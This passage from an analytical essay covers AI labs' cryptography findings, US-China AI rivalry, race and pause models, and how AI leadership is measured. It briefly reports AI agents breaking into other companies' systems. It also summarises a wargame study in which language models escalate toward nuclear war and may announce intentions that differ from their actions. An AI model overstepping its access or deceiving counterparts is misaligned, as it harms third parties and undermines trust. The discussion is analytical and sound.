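The new algorithm beats older ones only on much larger problems. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ *n*)² steps. The new attack is far slower at size 1,000, taking about 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but far faster at size 100,000, taking about 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such an attack can be useless today and still make cryptographers less confident in a design. CIRG expects someone to improve the algorithm soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

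CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum ciphers, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also recommends hybrids, which combine ciphers based on different mathematics, and wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient. In March, Stern had said that the NSA did not expect major revisions to its list.

On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed a separate set of discoveries about ciphers already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had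 learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that Whitehouse would not identify the ciphers or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the American government. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

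The companies have told the public that a danger exists and how to avoid it, but have withheld the details an attacker would need. The NSA and IBM made the opposite choice in 1974, when IBM protected its own cipher and warned nobody else.

### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), got no immediate response from the NSA and wrote that the companies seemed to be continuing the research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only tightly defined teams working closely with the NSA should do such research.

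The NSA could have had two motives for wanting fewer people to work on the flaws. The defensive motive was to reduce the chance of a leak before users had replaced the old ciphers. The other was to gain more time to read foreign messages that still used them. The public warning of 2 December fits the defensive motive better, because it encouraged everyone, including America's rivals, to stop using vulnerable ciphers. But the agency's record with DES and Dual_EC_DRBG makes the other motive hard to dismiss, and it may have had both.

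Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for caution in publishing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She mainly argues that a cipher becomes trustworthy by surviving determined attempts to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in research would not stop adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her on this point in their statement.

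Two rival companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her second argument, since a third group could presumably do the same. But this doesn't show how soon that would happen. If foreign researchers were years behind, a short pause would do little harm, and could help if the findings would otherwise leak.

Goldwasser's first argument is strongest for new ciphers. Finding the flaw in HAWK before anyone adopted it saved users from replacing it later. Further attacks on ciphers that everyone already has to abandon are less useful, though they can show which systems to replace first. A sensible compromise might therefore restrict work on old ciphers more than work on their replacements. Goldwasser also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies, so her position may be fairly close to the NSA's if the agency asked only for small, coordinated teams.

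Withholding results also has drawbacks. Anthropic's two weeks of private review coincided with rumours of a catastrophic break, and thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes one critic who blamed the company's secrecy for unnecessary panic. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the disclosure.

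### Releasing something weak or failing to replace it

Waiting usually gives engineers time to make a reactor or rocket safer, but a cipher already in use becomes less safe as computers get faster and mathematicians learn more. Unsafe deployment in cryptography can therefore mean releasing a weak algorithm, as with the export ciphers and Dual_EC_DRBG, or continuing to use an algorithm after its weakness is known. Users have usually taken many years to act on a public warning.

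| Weak technology | Public warning | End of approval or use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 2005 | 28 |
| Export-strength web encryption | 1995 | From 2015 | At least 20 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| RSA and similar ciphers, against quantum computers | 1994 | 2035, the American federal deadline | 41 |

The quantum row overstates the neglect, because good replacements did not exist in 1994. But delay also matters more in that case than the dates suggest, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a government takes 5 years to change its ciphers, and its last messages under the old ones must stay secret for 25 years, those messages are safe only if nobody can break the old ciphers within 30 years. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the NSA as saying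 that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. A 20-year change would extend the 30 years to 45.

An executive order of June 2026 requires American agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Private companies reacted faster to the December news. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare, which handles much of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. NIST has promised a faster timetable but has not yet given new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

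Moving too fast could repeat the first kind of error if users adopted a design like HAWK or SIKE before anyone found its flaw. Hybrids reduce this risk because an attacker has to break both ciphers. Another safeguard is to build systems so that engineers can change the cipher without rebuilding everything else. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* notes that changes often take years because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography.

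### A lead without a power transition

No power transition caused the earlier episodes. The Soviet Union was far from parity when the NSA limited DES to keep a lead it already had. The export limits lasted through most of the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no challenger. The same dominant government started the AES contest in 1997, so its overall power cannot explain both policies. When NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, China's economy was about a fifth the size of America's at market exchange rates. China was much closer by the time of the post-quantum standards, yet the United States chose them openly and adopted them for its own secrets. If a leading state's decline made shared standards worse, the post-quantum standards should have been worse than the earlier ones.

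A different shift may be under way within the United States, in who leads at finding weaknesses. In the 1970s the government helped a company keep an important flaw secret, whereas in 2026 it learned of such flaws from private companies. The lead had moved at least partly from a government agency to AI laboratories. How long the United States as a whole stays ahead depends partly on the gap between American and Chinese AI.

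The American agencies expect adversaries and criminals to gain the same capabilities and cite this as a reason to upgrade quickly, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Fear of being overtaken is therefore making governments and companies adopt a safety measure faster. A rival's progress in code-breaking makes it more urgent to replace weak ciphers, provided that the leader cares more about protecting its own messages than about reading everyone else's. This differs from rocketry, where a rival's progress tempted NASA to skip a test flight.

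## The United States and China in artificial intelligence

The United States is both the dominant state and the front-runner in artificial intelligence, and China is the only country likely to overtake it in either role. Whether the two have reached parity in overall power depends on the measure. China's economy is about two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but larger when adjusted for China's lower prices. American politicians and companies often say that China could win the AI race, but that fear matters for safety only if it has led someone to loosen, delay or refuse a precaution.

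### China as a reason not to slow down

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The administration also promised to remove regulations that stood in the way. Four months earlier, OpenAI had submitted proposals for the plan, in which it asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that Chinese laboratories were narrowing America's lead. These documents connect rivalry with lighter regulation in general, but they do not identify a specific test or safeguard that anyone dropped.

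President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and put the lead at a year or more. Within days he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

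Trump named a rival while refusing to slow down, and such a statement from a head of government is better evidence than most of the nuclear and space cases offer. But he cited a comfortable lead, not a fear of losing. In most race models, a front-runner that far ahead can be more cautious, and Hanford's managers did lengthen their cooling times while no other country had a bomb. Trump instead chose to protect the lead rather than give up part of it for more caution.

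In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order set 30 days of early access, while earlier drafts had set 90. The change reduces safety by giving outsiders two months less to find problems, but it is not clear that China was the reason for it. Developers also had commercial reasons to want a shorter wait.

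The Trump administration might have avoided regulating AI even without Chinese competition. In early 2025 it dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety, as part of a cost-cutting drive with no obvious connection to China.

### Talks with Beijing

Some decisions favored cooperation or caution over competition. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* connects the talks with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release because hackers could have exploited it. Anthropic delayed this leading product while China was trying to catch up. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments wanted to keep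 such models away from "non-state actors". Those actors would endanger both countries, whichever one leads in AI.

The United States and China agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

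HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent went further in November, when he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the promised exchange on AI took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the main disputes over AI chips unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

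Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline fourteen years after the first Soviet bomb, and only after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China agreed on their AI channel much earlier in their rivalry and without a crisis on that scale. But a channel for reporting accidents slows neither side down, so the agreement is little evidence of whether either would give up an advantage.

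### China's policy and its laboratories

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, most recently in Shenzhen. In November 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* quotes him as saying the organisation could make AI a "public good for the international community", and notes that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

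China, the challenger, is offering common rules and the United States, the dominant state, is rejecting them, which reverses their roles in hegemonic stability theory. China's offer may be partly self-interested, because a laggard loses less than a front-runner from rules that slow everyone, and a body in Shanghai would give China influence over the rules. The United States met the same suspicion in 1946 when, as the front-runner, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan.

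Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of AI services that could influence public opinion, and to register their algorithms, before offering the services to the public. These rules cover political content as well as physical danger, so strict enforcement does not necessarily make a model less dangerous. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu signed the international commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and that December seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour.

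Outsiders know much less about whether the laboratories keep these promises. Several laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so foreign researchers can test the finished models. But those researchers cannot see what a laboratory tested before release or whether anyone asked for a delay.

### Three dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It warns that the United States might lose such a race, and that the race might lead to war. A race would speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles.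 Both sides might then enter a war expecting to win it.

The third danger is that humans lose control of the technology. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that an AI system pursues the goals they intend, which is known as the alignment problem. A race leaves less time to solve it, takes money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Loss of control would be a shared disaster, so Rendall and colleagues recommend that whoever solves alignment problems should share the solutions, as the United States shared the principle behind locks on nuclear weapons.

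They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least for now. AI research is less secret and has fewer controls than nuclear weapons research had, and China's public statements and actions do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who thinks that American actors have created and promoted almost the whole story of such a race, with technology companies doing much of the lobbying. Washington has also been inconsistent, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

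Rendall and colleagues say that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing. If they are right, American fear of China resembles the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. But Germany had given up on its bomb, whereas Chinese companies are plainly trying to build better models. Public behaviour is also weak evidence of a government's aims, because a challenger avoiding early hostility, as Duan describes, would look much like a state that had no wish to race. Rendall and colleagues allow for this with the word "yet", and they warn that American talk of a race could lead China to start racing.

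### What a lead could buy

The best-known case for racing is also an argument about safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to spend time on alignment when the most dangerous systems arrived. If the two countries were level, he argued, neither could risk stopping. A lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips, and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined it.

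*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides some support for the idea. It models a leader and a follower, which advances through its own research and through diffusion, as it learns from what the leader has already done. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so the pause shrinks the lead by less than one might first expect. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure China's actual position. Better protection against theft would allow a longer pause by slowing diffusion.

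In the same model, some domestic safety rules can raise the total risk to the world even though they lower the leading country's own risk. These rules slow development most near the end, when systems are most capable, which can let the follower catch up at that stage.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China accepting an American monopoly without going to war, and on the United States caring about safety once it has one. The second objection seems especially strong after September 2026, when Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, because a lead gives time for safety work only if the leading country is willing to slow down.

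### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence could also try to stop the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Any state that sought dominance through AI would expect others to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

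In reply, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, questioned whether sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone. Another RAND paper, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examined the risk of preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues draw on it when they write that neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They add that an attack could become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and that Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

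Much of the dispute over sabotage is about how long the damage would last. Suppose enmity is 0.5, on the scale where a shared disaster counts as 1. Sabotage that cuts the rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is then worth 0.05, so a government would gain if the added risk of nuclear war were below 5 per cent. If the rival can rebuild in a few months and its chance falls by only 1 point, the limit drops to 0.5 per cent. American presidents rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union when the Soviet arsenal was still small, which suggests that leaders are reluctant to launch such attacks.

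The threat of sabotage could harm safety even if nobody carried the threat out. A government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its laboratories and limit who knows about them, and it would probably exclude outside inspectors.

### Language models as rising and declining powers

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used language models to play out power transitions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time. Sometimes the game replaced a nuclear-level action with a more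 extreme one to imitate an accident.

Two of the seven scenarios described a rising challenger confronting a declining hegemon. Payne concludes that the results support the core predictions of power transition theory. The models playing declining powers expressed concern about looking weak, and Payne found reasoning about acting before an opportunity closed in every game based on these scenarios.

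Much of this reasoning came from the instructions. In the scenario, the declining power was told that appearing weak would speed its decline, and the rising power was told that this was its moment to challenge the established order. Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", yet Payne counts that phrase as evidence for the theory. Payne also cites aggressors' faster escalation in these games as evidence that rising powers take risks, but the aggressor was always State A, which was the declining power in one of the two scenarios.

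Payne answers the general objection about prompting by pointing out that the same prompts produced very different play. In games without a deadline against other models, Claude won all six by escalating steadily, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four. The wording therefore did not determine how far each model would go, though this does not establish whether the models would have reasoned about closing windows if nobody had mentioned them. They also learned from text that includes decades of writing on nuclear strategy and the rise and fall of great powers, so they may repeat the theory that the experiment is meant to test. A fairer test would give the models only figures for each side's strength over time and leave out the words "rising", "declining" and "hegemon".

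The effect of deadlines may be more informative. In games with a time limit, GPT-5.2 won six of eight against other models and became far more willing to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Britain's rush to make tritium before a test ban was a similar response to a fixed date. But the scenarios with deadlines often had higher stakes, including the destruction of the player's government, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. The models also never had to decide whether to release a technology before testing it, which is a different choice from escalating a crisis.

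### Firms that would race without China

American laboratories compete with each other as well as with China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, models three laboratories in one country with no foreign rival. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. A rule setting the same share of computing power for research at every laboratory would lengthen it to 69 months.

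| How the laboratories set their speed | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each races to win a commercial prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each decides alone, but speed does not help it win | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

The difference comes from how much a month's delay must improve safety before anyone will accept it. Under a common rule, the month must reduce the model's measure of danger by 0.25 per cent to make up for the later rewards. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times that reduction, or 0.75 per cent. Being slower than its competitors also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points. A racing laboratory therefore refuses any month of delay that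 reduces danger by less than about 8.3 per cent.

The calibration is only illustrative. The 18-month figure and the 75 per cent starting risk are assumptions from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to fit them. The 69-month figure comes from the model, but it requires laboratories to put less than a thousandth of their computing power into making models more capable, which no company would willingly accept. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent.

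Even so, the model shows that commercial competition could produce extreme haste without any rivalry between states. For example, OpenAI's safety policy has since April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. That developer could equally be Chinese or American. A company that cites China in arguing against a rule may be sincere and also have commercial reasons to oppose it.

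Measures that slow the race between laboratories can speed up the race between the United States and China. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese laboratories could also read the findings, so the United States would lose some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted it to use for safety work.

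### Rules made during rivalry

On 29 September 2026, three days after refusing to slow AI development, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the process. The controls are meant to prevent dangers such as models hacking into systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed cases in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

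The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", but the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Gan estimates that if such audits persuaded every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would not fall further because the laboratories would also put more into capability research, leaving less for their customers.

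On the day of the signing, Trump said that the competition would have "a winner and a loser". Rivalry therefore did not prevent a safety agreement, but the agreement did not limit the pace of the race. The US government has also been less open about its own role. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models so that Congress could use it to write a law.

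Other countries have tried to make rules without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera. On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

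Keohane argues that a few strong states can replace a hegemon, but this requires those states to take part, and the two strongest have not. The Paris Call reaches two of the leading American laboratories directly, which no nuclear agreement could have done when governments owned the bombs. But a company's promise is weaker than a treaty, and a competitor that has not signed can make that promise harder to keep. It is too early to judge the British and UN proposals, which have not yet been adopted.

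A rule that slowed both countries would need a way to catch cheating. In Gan's model of a pause between two states, each can safely stop only if it would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips that a cheat could use to move faster. In the main example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years. Once it drops below about 7 months, deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth, so the pause can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

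An agreement to pause AI development becomes harder to keep as the gap between the two countries narrows. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American lead in chips may therefore make a pause easier to keep, but it also gives China less reason to trust the country proposing one.

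*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a first step, the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would help each judge the danger and prepare for later inspections, without requiring either country to slow down. The incident channel could grow into such an exchange, but Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was ahead.

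## Why leadership is harder to define for a technology with no end point

There is no agreed way to measure leadership in AI, which is partly why both a comfortable lead and a disappearing one can be used to support the same policy. President Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason not to slow AI development. His AI adviser David Sacks had earlier argued that the United States must not slow down after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in the summer of 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

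### What makes economic leadership usable

Power transition theory can use economic size as its measure because most analysts accept roughly the same scale, the figures change slowly, and published statistics show when one country passes another.

Even this scale is open to dispute. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate over Ding's book, the political scientist David Kang stresses population. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per head. Ding prefers to combine size with efficiency, and thinks China has further to go than Japan had at its peak in the early 1990s. He puts China's GDP at about 65 per cent of America's, compared with 71 per cent for Japan then. He puts Japan's peak output per head at about 85 per cent of the American level.

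The two Japanese figures seem to use different scales. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 per cent of American output per head its economy would have been about 43 per cent as large. The 71 per cent is presumably at market exchange rates. Japan's economy was below the four-fifths mark for parity on either scale, yet Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that fear of being overtaken by Japan gripped American policymakers in the 1980s.

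Disputes like this do limited harm when the numbers move slowly, because governments have years to compare measures before they act.

When a technology has an end point, people can tell who reached it first without a good scale for measuring progress. The United States was clearly the first to land people on the Moon, and its nuclear monopoly ended on a particular day in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. But reaching an end point first doesn't settle who will lead afterward. Britain flew the first jet airliner and still lost the market to Boeing.

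Code-breaking has no end point. Key length is a rough measure of a cipher's strength, but a government that finds a shortcut for breaking the cipher keeps the method secret, so its rivals may not know for decades that it has pulled ahead.

AI companies publish much more, but once most models pass a test, it no longer separates them, and researchers write a harder one. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by dividing the past few years into eras and setting the best score in each to 100. On the tests of the first era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama-2-70B, then a leading open model, averaged 39.9. These scores show who was ahead within an era, but a 90 in one era is not equivalent to a 90 in the next.

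The testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index shows how quickly this happens. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on it. By the autumn the firm had changed its set of tests, and the newer Fable 5.1 scored about 53. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that after a further revision Fable 5.2 led in November at its maximum setting, but tied with its main rivals at 62 when run one setting lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, using a benchmark of 206 tasks that covers fields such as chip design, biology and law but deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The leader can also change within days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November.

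### Has China reached parity in AI?

Most estimates of China's position compare the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but developers keep those of a closed model private. Researchers measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads if only open-weight models count.

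A short lag in time can correspond to a large gap in ability. In June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June Fable 5 had already reached 60. The faster the leaders improve, the more each month of delay matters. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and more probably six, and remarked that although the number of months had fallen, "the months are denser now".

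The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Interconnects AI suggests one reason for the difference. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training exercises, and close followers, often in China, later buy the same exercises at a steep discount, which lets them catch up quickly on the skills the exercises cover. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

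The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. A government may care more about this gap than about a general score, but the gap is a poor measure of how much damage the trailing side could do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks.

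These lags measure only part of each country's capability. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is a closed Chinese model, so China's best models may be more capable than its open-weight ones. American companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they have released.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means open models can handle tasks about 57 per cent as long. But open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

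Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Dborin's *Prediction* extended a similar trend and predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's figure of four months.

China looks much weaker in computing power. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison leaves out both countries' other data centres and how well each uses its chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes adding up a country's computing power and counting its leading models in the latest generation, in the last three generations and overall, much as analysts compare air forces by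 generations of fighter aircraft. The paper calls these measures notional, and analysts would still have to decide where each generation of AI begins.

By some measures of adoption, China leads. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, seven of the ten busiest models in August were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* reports that 70 per cent of developers who adapted an existing model between late 2023 and March 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen. But closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers in a Mozilla survey used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into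 a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models.

The table applies the four-fifths standard for parity to these figures.

| Measure | China's position | Parity? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test score, June 2026 | 51 against 60, or 85% | Yes | A point has no fixed value |
| Length of task, September 2026 | About 57% | No | Tasks that need more than even odds of success |
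| Lag on general tests, December 2026 | About 3 months | Cannot be calculated | Closed Chinese models, unreleased American ones |
| Lag in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cannot be calculated | Harm that an older model can still do |
| Size of a top data centre, November 2026 | About 7% | No | All other sites |
| Busiest models on OpenRouter, August 2026 | 7 of the top 10 | Yes | Customers who deal directly with closed providers |
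| Revenue on OpenRouter, 2025 | 4% for all open models | No | The value of free use |

Officials can choose the first row to argue that China has caught up, or the data centres to argue that it is far behind. With GDP, the choice is mainly between two exchange rates.

### Power through diffusion

Popularity with developers is only a small part of what Ding means by diffusion. Ding argues that a great power's rise to hegemony depends on how widely it uses a *general-purpose technology*, one with many applications that keeps improving and works well with other inventions. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are standard examples. FAI's *From laboratory to hegemony* quotes Drezner's summary of the older view, that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

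His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it spread mechanisation through many industries, helped by a large class of engineers and by institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings. In the second, Germany had the best chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, while American companies used computers across the economy and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

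Japan is the most useful case because the two theories make different predictions about it. If leading sectors determined which country led, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding also compared a larger group of countries and found evidence of a link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers. For AI, he thinks the United States is better placed than China, which lags in software skills and in businesses' use of digital technology.

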